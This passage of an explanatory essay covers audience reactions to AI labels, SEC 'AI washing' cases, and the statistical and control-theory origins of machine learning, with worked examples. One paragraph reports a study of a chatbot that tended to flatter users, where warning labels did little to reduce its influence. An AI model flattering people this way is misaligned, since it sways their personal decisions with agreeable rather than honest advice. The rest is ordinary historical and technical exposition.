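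People may also respond to the belief that an AI is present, whatever they have heard about its quality. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, gave 64 people the task of identifying a letter that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. For half of the trials, the researchers said that an AI was adjusting the task to each person's stress, supposedly measured by electrodes on their fingers, but there was no AI. One group had read that the system was reliable and improved performance, and the other that it was risky and made performance worse. Both groups expected to do better with the AI, and both did slightly better when they thought it was on. A second study, with 95 people online, found the same expectations but did not retest performance. Kloft and colleagues compared an imaginary AI only with no AI, so calling the imaginary system a "computer program"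 might have had the same effect.

### When there is money at stake

Most of these experiments measured what people said, or what they did in a short task for a small payment. The best evidence from real spending concerns a slightly different kind of label, which says who wrote a text. For *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues worked with an online car marketplace in Asia where the average car cost about $62,000. Between November 2024 and August 2025, they randomly assigned 152,634 shoppers to see a summary of customer reviews or none. Some summaries gave both strengths and weaknesses, others gave only strengths, and each kind carried an "AI-Generated" label, a "Human Editor-Generated" label or no label.

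For balanced summaries, the AI label raised requests for a dealer consultation from 2.5% to 3.0% but cut purchases from 0.10% to 0.05%. Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers believed the AI had processed many reviews, so they took both the strengths and the weaknesses more seriously, and that the weaknesses mattered more when they decided whether to buy. The purchase figures come from only 70 sales without the label and 38 with it. For purely positive summaries, the purchase rate was about 0.12% both with and without the label, although Choi and colleagues say the label increased purchases.

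Two other studies suggest that a label can change people's opinion of a text or chatbot without changing much else. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made people rate a text about a policy as less accurate and lowered their interest in the policy, but did not change their support for it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A plain notice that it was an AI had no detectable effect on how they saw it. Stronger warnings, about flattery or its effects, lowered trust slightly, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but did little to reduce the influence of the chatbot's advice.

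None of this shows what would happen in a courtroom. To find out, a court could show judges each defendant's estimated probability of missing the next hearing, randomly label it "statistical estimate" or "AI prediction", and compare how many defendants they released under each label. Unlike a judge, an online participant who reads about such a score doesn't have to answer for the decision or use the score again the next day. A judge who has seen hundreds of scores may stop noticing what they are called, or may have formed a view of the product that no label could change. The defendant may never learn what the system is called. Label experiments also hold the system constant, whereas in practice the name can affect which system a court buys and how much checking it gets.

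### Selling AI that is not there

Candrian and Scherer cite a finding that start-ups identified as AI companies raise 15% to 50% more in a funding round than other technology start-ups. The name may not be the cause, since AI companies may also differ from the others in what they build and whom they employ. But the finding gives founders a reason to use the name, as researchers have used it as a brand with their own funders. Claiming to use AI when the product contains little or none is called AI washing.

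The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced its first two cases of this kind against investment advisers on 18 March 2024. According to SEC (2024), the Toronto firm Delphia claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it used AI and machine learning to choose investments using its clients' data. It advertised that the data would "make our artificial intelligence smarter" so that it could predict which companies were about to succeed. The SEC found that Delphia did not have the capabilities it claimed.

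The other firm, Global Predictions of San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" in 2023 and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". The SEC found both claims false or misleading. It also charged the firm over matters unrelated to AI, including falsely claiming to offer tax-loss harvesting (selling investments that have lost value to reduce a client's tax bill). Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. Global Predictions told Bloomberg Law that it had clarified in its marketing how it uses AI (*SEC Fines Two Firms for Bogus Artificial Intelligence Claims*, 2024).

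The SEC brought these cases under existing law. Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024) explains that the SEC charged both firms under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and its own Marketing Rule, which forbids registered advisers to publish advertisements containing untrue statements of material fact. The SEC did not have to decide where statistics ends and AI begins, because it alleged that the firms had never built what they advertised. Davis Polk's *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update* (2024) summarises the allegations in the same way.

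Later cases also involved missing technology. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that Presto had claimed to eliminate human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders still needed a person to step in. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. Prosecutors alleged that he had raised more than $40 million for an app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases, while contractors in the Philippines completed them by hand.

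The SEC says it is still looking for such cases. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in an October 2026 interview that the agency was reviewing what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that SEC lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, and for fraudsters who use AI to deceive people on social media. However, the SEC is bringing fewer enforcement actions overall. It brought 348 of all kinds in the year to September 2026 (SEC, 2026), which WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) describes as a continued decline. The total does not show how many concerned AI washing.

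Careful counts of mislabelled products are scarce. The best-known figure covers companies and comes from a 2019 review by the London investment firm MMC Ventures. The firm examined 2,830 European start-ups thought to be AI companies and found no evidence in about 40% of them that AI was important to what they sold. Outside directories, not the founders, had classified some of these companies as AI, so the figure is not a count of false claims, although the press often presented it as one and Langer and colleagues cite one such report. It is also too old to describe the present market, in which a start-up can add real AI to almost any product by paying for access to a large language model.

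Any new count would need a definition of AI. Candrian and Scherer note that some parts of "Einstein AI", a Salesforce software product, rely on basic regression analysis. They consider this AI washing because their definition of AI excludes traditional statistical techniques. Under a broader definition, which they also discuss, even a simple regression counts as AI and Salesforce's label is accurate.

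### Calling it just statistics

Some organisations have the opposite incentive. A vendor may do better by calling its product "statistics" or "software" if customers distrust AI or a law exempts simple models. *Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* (Lindinger, Schiermeier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 470 European heart patients about decisions on whether to implant a defibrillator, a device that can restart a normal heartbeat. The patients were more willing to leave the decision to "personalized risk prediction" than to "AI", although a risk prediction model can be built with AI. Each term came with its own explanatory video, so the patients may have been reacting to the videos rather than the names. Still, these results would give a hospital a reason to prefer the term "personalized risk prediction".

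Documented cases of an organisation avoiding the term "AI" to escape scrutiny are harder to find. Vendors of expert systems renamed their products "business logic" in the 1990s, but they did so to escape a bad reputation rather than regulation. Proving that a firm wanted to avoid scrutiny would probably take internal documents, or a product whose description changed just as a new rule came into force. AI washing is easier to expose because a regulator can ask to see the AI, whereas a firm that calls its product "statistics" may be telling the truth, since much of machine learning is statistics.

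## How much of machine learning is older statistics?

Most of the arithmetic in machine learning is older than the electronic computer. Astronomers were fitting formulas to data by 1805, and in 1847 a French mathematician described the step-by-step search that developers still use to train neural networks. Networks with many layers are newer, and so is the discovery that very large ones predict well where standard statistical theory gave no reason to expect it.

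The term "machine learning" is now also applied to older statistical methods. Scharf (2026), in *Astrobiology in the Time of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that people now use it even for fitting a straight line to data points.

### Least squares and gradient descent

An astronomer calculating a comet's orbit has many observations and only a few unknown numbers to find. Each observation supplies an equation, but because every observation is slightly wrong, no set of values satisfies all the equations. Adrien-Marie Legendre's *On the Method of Least Squares*, an appendix to his 1805 book on comets, recommends the values that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.

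Legendre pointed out that the ordinary average is the simplest case of least squares. Suppose three measurements of the same length come out as 10, 11 and 15. If the true length is 12, the errors are 2, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 14. If it is 11, the squares are 1, 0 and 16, which add up to 17. The average, 12, gives the smallest sum of any value. The landlord who fits a line to two hundred rents also minimizes the sum of squared errors, but with two unknowns, the line's slope and intercept.

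Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote in 1809 that he had used least squares since 1795. Stigler's *Gauss and the Invention of Least Squares* (1981) argues, though not conclusively, that Gauss probably had the method well before Legendre but failed to communicate it to his contemporaries. For machine learning, the dispute matters less than what Gauss added. Legendre had offered a practical rule that didn't involve probability. Gauss showed that if errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, the least-squares values are also the most probable ones. In 1922 the statistician Ronald Fisher turned a closely related idea, maximum likelihood, into a general principle for choosing the values that make the observed data most probable.

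Anyone with patience can solve least squares exactly for a straight line. Most other formulas have no such solution, so people have to search for good values. Augustin-Louis Cauchy described a way to search in a note of 18 October 1847. He too wanted to compute orbits, each with six unknowns. Lemaréchal (2012), in *Cauchy and the Gradient Method*, sets out the procedure. Start from a guess and work out how steeply the error rises as each unknown increases. Then move every unknown a little in the direction that reduces the error, in proportion to the steepness, and repeat from the new position. In the notation of *Acceleration Methods* (2021), one step of this "gradient descent" is

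xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − γₖ ∇f(xₖ)

where xₖ is the current guess, f is the error, ∇f is its slope in each direction and γₖ is the step size.

Cauchy was vague about whether the search would always reach the best answer, and he promised a fuller paper that does not seem to exist. The search can end in a dip that is not the lowest one, and people who train neural networks face the same uncertainty. They also save work by estimating the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (Fokoué, 2025) traces the theory behind this shortcut to a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro.

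### A network with one neuron

A straight line is a poor tool for yes-or-no outcomes, because it can produce a "probability" of 1.3 or −0.2. Logistic regression, the method behind the court's risk score, avoids this by passing the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant that neural network researchers call the bias. The probability p is 0.5 when z is 0, and it approaches 1 as z grows and 0 as z becomes more negative.

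The logistic curve began as a description of population growth. *The origins and development of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003) credits it to the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who published it between 1838 and 1847 and used it to predict that Belgium's population would level off at 6.6 million. It was 10.2 million when Cramer wrote. In 1944 Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, proposed using the curve for experiments such as finding what dose of an insecticide kills an insect. Leading statisticians looked down on the idea. The rival method, the probit, was based on a theory that each insect has its own tolerance for the poison, and Berkson's method had no comparable theory. But Berkson's was easier to calculate by hand, and it spread faster in laboratories than in journals. Around 1960 David Cox and others extended it to outcomes that depend on several inputs.

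An artificial neuron also passes a weighted sum through a function. If that function is the S-shaped curve, the neuron and the logistic regression are the same formula. They usually share a training method too. Fokoué notes that minimising cross-entropy, the standard error measure for such a neuron, is maximum likelihood under another name.

For example, one training step might start with a neuron whose only input is 2 and whose weight and bias are both 0. The correct answer is 1.

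- The weighted sum is 0 × 2 + 0 = 0, so the probability is 0.5.
- The shortfall is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- For this formula, Cauchy's rule reduces to adding learning rate × shortfall × input to the weight, and learning rate × shortfall to the bias. The learning rate is the step size, here 0.1.
- The weight becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1, and the bias becomes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.
- The new sum is 0.1 × 2 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the probability rises to about 0.56.

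A second step on the same example takes it to about 0.62. With thousands of examples, the weights settle where the adjustments from different examples cancel out.

A deep network stacks many of these units in layers. Fokoué describes the result as a "deep, hierarchical" version of the statistical family to which logistic regression belongs. That describes the formula fairly but leaves out the difficulty of training the network. It is easy to see how much each weight in a single neuron contributed to an error, but in a deep network the error has to be traced back through every layer. Researchers needed backpropagation, which has roots in control theory, to do this efficiently.

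### The same rule in a modem

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron and the Adaline, a machine that Bernard Widrow and his student Ted Hoff built at Stanford, had learning rules of almost the same form as the step above. Each rule changes a weight by the learning rate times the error times the input, but the two define the error differently.

Rosenblatt's rule compares the correct answer with the machine's final yes-or-no decision. If the decision is right, the error is zero and the weights don't change. If the machine outputs "no" when the answer is "yes", the rule adds a fraction of each input to that input's weight, and it subtracts the fraction if the mistake is the other way round. If some set of weights sorts all the examples correctly, the rule will find one in a finite number of steps; otherwise, the weights never stop changing.

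Widrow and Hoff compared the correct answer with the weighted sum, before the machine turned that sum into a decision. Suppose the target is 1, any sum above zero counts as "yes", and the input is again 2. With a weight and bias of 0.1 each, the sum is 0.3. The decision is right, so Rosenblatt's rule would leave the weight and bias unchanged, but the Widrow-Hoff rule still gives an error of 0.7. At a learning rate of 0.1, it raises the weight to 0.24 and the bias to 0.17, so the sum becomes 0.65. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, call the rule "basically an iterative implementation of linear regression". The rule applies Legendre's least-squares criterion by Cauchy's method of gradient descent, one example at a time.

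*Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) describes the Adaline, a machine about the size of a lunch pail. An operator set a pattern, such as a letter T, on a four-by-four grid of switches, read the error from a meter, and turned each of 17 knobs to remove one-seventeenth of the error. The machine could usually adapt after ten to twenty patterns. Widrow and Hoff reported that the work "requires no thought on the part of the operator", and they were already developing a way to automate it.

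Widrow drove to Dartmouth in the summer of 1956 to hear the founders of AI, and Stanford Magazine's *Trailblazer of Computers That Learn* (2026) quotes him as saying that he could not get the idea of building "a thing that thinks" out of his head. The Widrow-Hoff rule had its great commercial success in telephone equipment. A telephone line smears the pulses a modem sends, so that each overlaps its neighbours. To undo this, the receiving modem multiplies each of the last several samples of the signal by a weight and adds up the results. The rule adjusts the weights until the pulses are distinct again.

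The modem isn't told which pulses were really sent, so Robert Lucky of Bell Labs had it treat its own decisions as the correct answers. Even before any adjustment, at least nine in ten of these decisions are right, so the weights improve on average, which makes later decisions more reliable. Widrow and Winter's 1988 article *Neural Nets for Adaptive Filtering and Adaptive Pattern Recognition* reports that the filter let a modem send about four times as much data through the same line.

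Echo cancellers remove the echo created when part of a caller's speech leaks back at the point where a local telephone line joins a long-distance one. *An Adaptive Echo Canceller* (1967), from Bell Labs, explains that the echo becomes more disturbing as the delay lengthens, which made it a serious problem for satellite calls. An adaptive filter learns to reproduce the echo from the original speech, and the equipment subtracts the copy.

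Widrow and Winter point out that the filter in a modem, together with the part that rounds its output to a decision, is a single Adaline. By 1988 all high-speed modems contained one, while neural networks had yet to make a comparable commercial impact. But neural networks and modem filters had developed as separate fields, and the people who built modems called their work adaptive signal processing. The Franklin Institute's *Bernard Widrow* also uses that name in its citation for a medal he received for the work. In Stanford Engineering's obituary of Widrow, Hoff speaks of "the early days of what we now call AI". This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that hardly anyone at the time thought of a modem as containing artificial intelligence, much as IBM did not use the name for Fred Jelinek's speech recognition.

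### Predicting the next word by counting

Widrow and Hoff also considered how to predict the next digit in a long string of ones and zeros. They suggested cutting a record of the string into pieces, sorting the pieces by their last digit, and looking for what distinguishes the two piles. One can then predict the next digit by classifying the digits before it. Language models do this with words, using an idea that was already old by 1960.

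In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov published a count of vowels and consonants in 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. About 43% of the letters were vowels, but the chance of a vowel was only about 13% after another vowel and about 66% after a consonant. Markov wanted to show that the laws of probability could cover events that depend on one another, and had no interest in producing text.

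Claude Shannon generated text by hand from the statistics of English for *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He picked a word from a book, opened the book at another page, read on until he met the same word, and wrote down the word after it. He repeated this to produce a passage that begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Each pair of neighbouring words is plausible, but the passage as a whole is meaningless. For *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked people to guess a text letter by letter. He used their results to estimate that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter once the reader has seen the previous hundred letters. The figure would be almost 4.8 if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely and unrelated. Developers still measure a language model's training error in essentially this way,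 using the probability the model assigned to the text that actually came next.

Anyone can build a word-count model by hand from a training text of three short sentences, such as "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat". After "the", "cat" occurs twice and "dog" once, so the model gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. It gives "sat" and "ran" probabilities of 1/2 each after "cat". After "dog", it gives "sat" a probability of 1 and every other word 0.

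"The dog ran" now has a probability of zero because it doesn't appear in those three sentences. A simple fix is to add one to every count. The text has five different words, so the probability of "ran" after "dog" becomes 1/6. But the probability of "the" after "dog" is also 1/6, because the table of counts contains no information about how dogs are like cats.

Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google addressed the problem by using more text. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007) counted sequences of up to five words in as many as two trillion words of text and stored up to 300 billion of them. If a five-word sequence had never occurred, the program dropped the first word, looked up the remaining four, and multiplied the score by 0.4. The team named this method "Stupid Backoff" and found that with enough text it came close to the best of the more complex methods. The "large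 language models" in the title were tables of counts. The largest held more numbers than the 175 billion weights in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 neural language model.

A neural network replaces the table. Each word gets a list of numbers, which the network adjusts during training along with its other weights and uses to calculate the next word's probability. Suppose each word in the toy example has one number, and training has given "cat" 1.0 and "dog" 0.9, since both come before "sat". Suppose the network scores "sat" and "ran" at twice the current word's number, and the other three words at minus twice that number. After "dog", "ran" scores 1.8 and "the" scores −1.8. The network turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. "Ran" gets a probability of 0.48 and "the" about 0.01, although neither ever followed "dog" in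 the text.

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next pieces of text, and its last calculation is logistic regression for more than two outcomes. According to Cramer, statisticians independently invented this extension of logistic regression at least three times in the 1960s. Machine learning researchers call it softmax.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, made the case for learned lists of numbers with a similar example. A model that has seen "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should also assign a high probability to "A dog was running in a room". Their network beat the best word-count models they tried by about 24% on a collection of roughly a million words and by 8% on a larger collection of news stories. These margins are in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model has to choose from.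 Few people would have predicted ChatGPT from those figures. Later networks gained more from the approach because they could take in far longer passages. Tables of word counts don't work for such passages, since almost every sequence of twenty words is new.

The task, the measure of error and the final formula in pre-training all come from older statistical work. The change is in the learned representation of words and context, which lets a model give a sensible probability to a sentence that was not in its training data.

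### Breiman's two cultures

Statistics and machine learning grew apart even though they share much of their mathematics. Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent years as a consultant, blamed his own profession. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he pictured nature as a box that turns inputs into outputs. Statisticians in the first culture assume they know roughly what is in the box, for example a weighted sum plus random error. They estimate the weights and draw conclusions about nature from them. Members of the second culture treat the contents of the box as unknown and look for any procedure that accurately predicts the outputs on fresh data. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and said their approach had led to irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions.

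The two cultures differ in what they want from a formula, so they can use the same one. A criminologist might fit a logistic regression to court records to learn whether text-message reminders reduce missed hearings, and by how much, which requires the weight on reminders to be right. A company selling a risk score needs only the final probability to be right, and would replace the regression with a neural network that predicted better.

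Cox, who had done so much for logistic regression, replied to Breiman that he preferred to start from a scientific question rather than the data, and doubted that prediction was usually the real aim. The statistician Bradley Efron thought the article looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". They had a point, because a formula that predicts well can fail as a guide to action. Ice cream sales predict drownings, but banning ice cream would not prevent them. Breiman's complaint also had a precedent in his own field. Logistic regression was one of the first culture's standard models by 2001, but half a century earlier statisticians had thought it disreputable because it lacked a theory of the underlying mechanism.

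Statisticians have since moved a long way towards Breiman's position. *Statistics at a Crossroads* (He, Madigan and colleagues, 2019), a report to the US National Science Foundation after a workshop of about 48 researchers, says that distinctions between machine learning and statistics began to fall away in the 1990s. It lists deep neural networks among the advances in statistics, but still describes a difference of purpose, since statistics does not aim to imitate humans. It also warns that statistics must embrace data science or "decline and become irrelevant", which is a reason for the report to stress what statistics and machine learning have in common.

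He and colleagues go further and say that the algorithms behind the recent success of AI are "little changed from the 1980's", and that the change was in the supply of data. This is right about backpropagation but less convincing about the networks people train with it. The transformer dates from 2017, and its attention mechanism is much more than a larger version of what researchers had in 1986.

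### Is AI "applied statistics at scale"?

Fokoué, a statistician at the Rochester Institute of Technology, defends the strongest version of the claim. He writes that AI "is applied statistics at scale" and that its core "is, and has always been, statistical". In his view, computer science supplied the fast algorithms and the hardware, while statistics supplied the account of what learning is. The history of symbolic AI shows that the core has not always been statistical, but his claim about present systems deserves more attention.

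There are good reasons to regard much of machine learning as older statistics. Even for a model with a trillion weights, statistical theory explains why minimising cross-entropy makes the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data, why developers have to test on examples they did not use in training, and why a model trained on an unrepresentative sample will be wrong about people the sample doesn't represent. It also supplies the standard check on a model's confidence: about 80% of the predictions to which the model gives a probability of 0.8 should turn out to be correct.

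But statistical theory was misleading on one central question, how large a model should be. The usual teaching was that a model with too many adjustable numbers will overfit, meaning it matches the accidents of its training data and then fails on new cases. Widrow and Hoff's rule of thumb was that training takes several times as many examples as the machine has inputs. A single neuron has about one adjustable number, or weight, per input, so the rule calls for several examples per weight. Modern networks often have far more weights than examples, yet they can still do well on new cases.

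In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) showed how badly the usual reasoning fitted such networks. They randomly relabelled 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and lorries. A network with about 1.6 million weights learned every random label. There was no pattern to find, so it must have memorised them, and it did no better than chance on new photographs. With the true labels, the same network also fitted the training set perfectly, yet it classified about 86% of new photographs correctly, even without the usual precautions against overfitting.

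This undercuts a standard argument for trusting a model. If a type of model is too limited to fit random labels, its success on real labels is evidence that it has found something real. The network in the experiment could fit random labels, so it could have memorised the true ones in the same useless way, and the argument doesn't explain why it didn't. Likewise, a network with enough weights could reproduce the toy language model's table of counts exactly, including the zero for "the dog ran".

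*Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off* (Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, 2019) described a pattern now known as double descent. As a model gets bigger, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as expected from the textbooks. The error peaks when the model is just about large enough to fit all its training data. Beyond that size, the error falls again, sometimes below the earlier minimum.

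Part of the explanation lies in Legendre's and Cauchy's own methods. Legendre dealt with problems that had more equations than unknowns. The opposite case arises when a line with a weight and a bias is fitted to a single data point, say one where the input is 2 and the correct output is 1. Infinitely many lines pass through that point. A weight of 100 with a bias of −199 fits it perfectly, and predicts 101 for an input of 3. But gradient descent that starts from zero will never reach that line. Because the input is 2, every step changes the weight by twice as much as the bias, so the search ends at a weight of 0.4 and a bias of 0.2. Of all the lines that fit, this one has the smallest sum of squares of the weight and bias, and it predicts 1.4 for an input of 3. The training method therefore determines which perfect fit results, even though no one specified a preference among them.

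In 1995, reflecting on papers he had refereed for a neural network conference, Leo Breiman asked, "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" Peter Bartlett argued in the 1990s that the size of a network's weights can matter more than their number. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett et al., 2020) shows when a linear model can fit its data perfectly, errors included, and still predict well. Statistical theory therefore answers part of Breiman's question, but most of the explanation came after engineers had built the networks, and it is more complete for linear models than for deep ones.

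A defender of the name "applied statistics" can fairly answer that a subject can surprise the people who study it and still belong to their field. Physicists did not expect superconductivity, and it is still physics. But the puzzle does weaken the common inference that statisticians can predict what a language model will do because it is only statistics. They can say a good deal about its average error on text like its training text, but they cannot work out from that figure whether it will be able to write a working program.

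The description also fits some stages of training better than others. In pre-training, developers fit a model to existing text by maximum likelihood, a principle Fisher would have recognised. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Fokoué counts this as statistics too, arguing that an agent exploring its surroundings is in effect testing hypotheses about which actions earn rewards. That stretches the term "statistics". Developers do use statistical methods to estimate from a sample of attempts how to adjust the weights. But a coding agent rewarded whenever its program passes the tests is not being fitted to a record of what programmers did, and the attempts it learns from change as it learns.

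## Is a control loop a form of artificial intelligence?

A control loop counts as artificial intelligence if the term covers anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them to reach a target. Few people who built such loops called them artificial intelligence. But engineers who designed steering systems for ships and rockets worked out much of the mathematics that developers now use to train neural networks. They could also prove that some of their machines would stay stable, which nobody can yet do for a large language model.

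### From the thermostat to the helmsman

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) describes a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. With the dial at 20°C, the temperature keeps swinging between 19°C and 21°C.

Proportional control scales the response to the size of the error. Suppose it is 0°C outside and a room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than that. Keeping the room at a target of 20°C takes 2,000 watts. If the heater supplies 400 watts per degree of error, the room will settle at 16°C, where the error is 4 degrees and the room gains and loses 1,600 watts. The heater can't hold the room at 20°C, because it is off when the error is zero. Supplying 1,900 watts per degree gets the room to 19°C, but if the sensor lags behind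 the room, a strong response can also make the temperature overshoot.

Integral control removes the remaining error. It adds up the error over time, so the heat keeps increasing for as long as the room is too cold. By the time the error is gone, the accumulated total supplies the whole 2,000 watts. However, this total can also carry the room past its target. Derivative control counteracts that by responding to how fast the error is changing, so it reduces the heat when the room is warming quickly. Engineers add the three together and call the result PID control:

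u = Kₚ × e + Kᵢ × (sum of e over time) + K_d × (rate of change of e)

Here u is the controller's output and e is the error. The three K's, or gains, set the strength of each response, and somebody has to choose them.

Engineers used feedback long before they had a theory of it. From 1788 James Watt's steam engines had a governor, a pair of balls that swung outwards as the engine sped up, partly closing the steam valve. Some later governors made engines speed up and slow down in ever larger swings. In "On Governors" (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote equations for a small disturbance in such a machine and worked out when it would die away and when it would grow for the simpler designs.

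In 1922 Nicolas Minorsky, who worked on automatic steering for the US Navy, published an analysis of all three kinds of control. He had noticed that a good helmsman steers according to how far the ship is off course, eases the rudder when the ship is already turning back, and holds some rudder against a steady wind.

### Cybernetics as a theory of mind

Norbert Wiener took the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman, which is also the origin of "governor". He worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, and in a 1943 paper with Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow, he linked purpose to feedback. By their account, a torpedo that homes in on a ship has a purpose, as does a cat chasing a mouse. In his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, Wiener argued that animals and machines regulate themselves by the same principles.

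The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built a machine in 1948 that could change its own feedback. His homeostat had four connected units, each with a magnetic needle whose position affected the others. When a needle moved out of its safe range, a switch changed that unit's connections to another setting from a random list, and kept doing so until the needles settled. If Ashby reversed a connection, the machine could usually find a new stable arrangement, whereas a thermostat wired backwards would keep heating a hot room. But the homeostat's search was random, and would have taken far too long with many more units.

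Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, object that people now reduce cybernetics to feedback control. Wiener's programme also covered how to measure information and make decisions against an opponent. They credit it with inspiring a whole generation of work, including John von Neumann's game theory. The credit for game theory is too generous, since von Neumann had already proved its central theorem in 1928. They criticise Wiener's treatment of nonlinear systems, in which doubling a cause does not just double its effect. Wiener stressed in 1961 that learning machines would have to deal with nonlinearity, but he offered no effective way to do it.

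McCarthy kept his new field apart from cybernetics, and the two then competed for money. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (Rodemann and Bailie, 2025) quotes Peter Cariani's verdict that by the mid-1960s the supporters of symbolic AI had "ruthlessly defunded cybernetics research". Cariani's account is harsher than Allen Newell's, in which the groups split mainly over methods.

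Control research continued to contribute to machine learning under other names. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who founded much of the modern theory of learning from data, studied under Alexander Lerner, a leading Soviet practitioner of cybernetics. Rodemann and Bailie recount that the statistics division of the Soviet academy's proceedings rejected the pair's best-known paper, which the control sciences division published in 1968.

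### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

McCarthy argued that a thermostat can have only three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. In his account, its one goal is for the room to be OK, and it has no beliefs about the weather or about its own beliefs. He admitted that nobody needs this language to understand a thermostat, and that he was using it "partly as a provocation".

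McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Ascribing beliefs is most useful when people know little about how the machine works inside. Thermostats measure temperature in different ways, but the same three beliefs describe them all.

When it was too hot upstairs in McCarthy's house, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was wrong; a valve had stuck, so the controller could not shut off the hot water. Thinking in terms of beliefs gave McCarthy two faults to check for, but it also showed how little the system could be said to believe, since nothing in it registered that its command had failed.

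Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook gives a less provocative reason to include controllers. It defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. The simplest class, the simple reflex agent, applies fixed rules to its current reading alone, as a basic thermostat does. A PID controller arguably belongs one class higher, because it keeps a running total of past errors. Agents in the classes above that predict the results of their actions or weigh one outcome against another. Russell and Norvig add that the idea of an agent is a tool for analysing systems, not a strict division of the world into agents and non-agents. Their scheme is therefore a reason for engineers to study thermostats and chess programs together, but it isn't evidence that a thermostat has a mind.

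The philosopher John Searle thought McCarthy's claim absurd. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes his story of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had and being told the same three. Searle argued that any study of the mind has to start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this must be false. McCarthy conceded that a thermostat does not understand the concept "too cold", which belongs to our language. But he saw no reason to exclude simple cases like the thermostat, and later compared doing so to starting the number system at two because nobody needs zero or one to count.

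Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, asked what the thermostat's beliefs would be about. The same switch would regulate the water level in a tank if it were connected to a float, because nothing inside it is specific to heat or rooms. With more sensors and more ways to act, fewer descriptions would fit the machine, and it would make more sense to say that it had beliefs about rooms in particular. This is a better objection than Searle's because it explains what a thermostat lacks and allows for degrees. It also suggests why asking whether a machine is an agent is a poor way to find out what it can do. The textbook definition covers both a thermostat that switches one boiler on or off and a coding agent that can write a program to do something its user never mentioned.

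### Planning backwards from the end

*Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991) divides control problems into two kinds. In a tracking problem, the designer knows what the machine should do, such as hold 20°C or follow a course. In an optimal control problem, the designer knows only how to score the result. For example, a designer may not be able to specify how a walking robot should move each leg, but can still score it on moving forward, keeping its balance and avoiding damage.

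In the 1950s the American mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a method for such problems that starts with the last decision and works backwards. Suppose a boat is x metres off course. At each step the controller chooses an action u, which leaves the boat x + u metres off course. Each step carries a penalty of x² + u², which grows both when the boat is further off course and when the controller steers harder.

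With one step left, steering would take effect too late to matter, so the best action is 0 and the cost is x². With two steps left, the best action is the u that minimises x² + u² + (x + u)², where the last term is the cost of the final step. This gives u = −x/2. The same calculation then gives the best action with three steps left, and so on.

| Steps left | Best action | Lowest remaining cost |
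|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | x² |
| 2 | −1/2 × x | 3/2 × x² |
| 3 | −3/5 × x | 8/5 × x² |
| 4 | −8/13 × x | 21/13 × x² |

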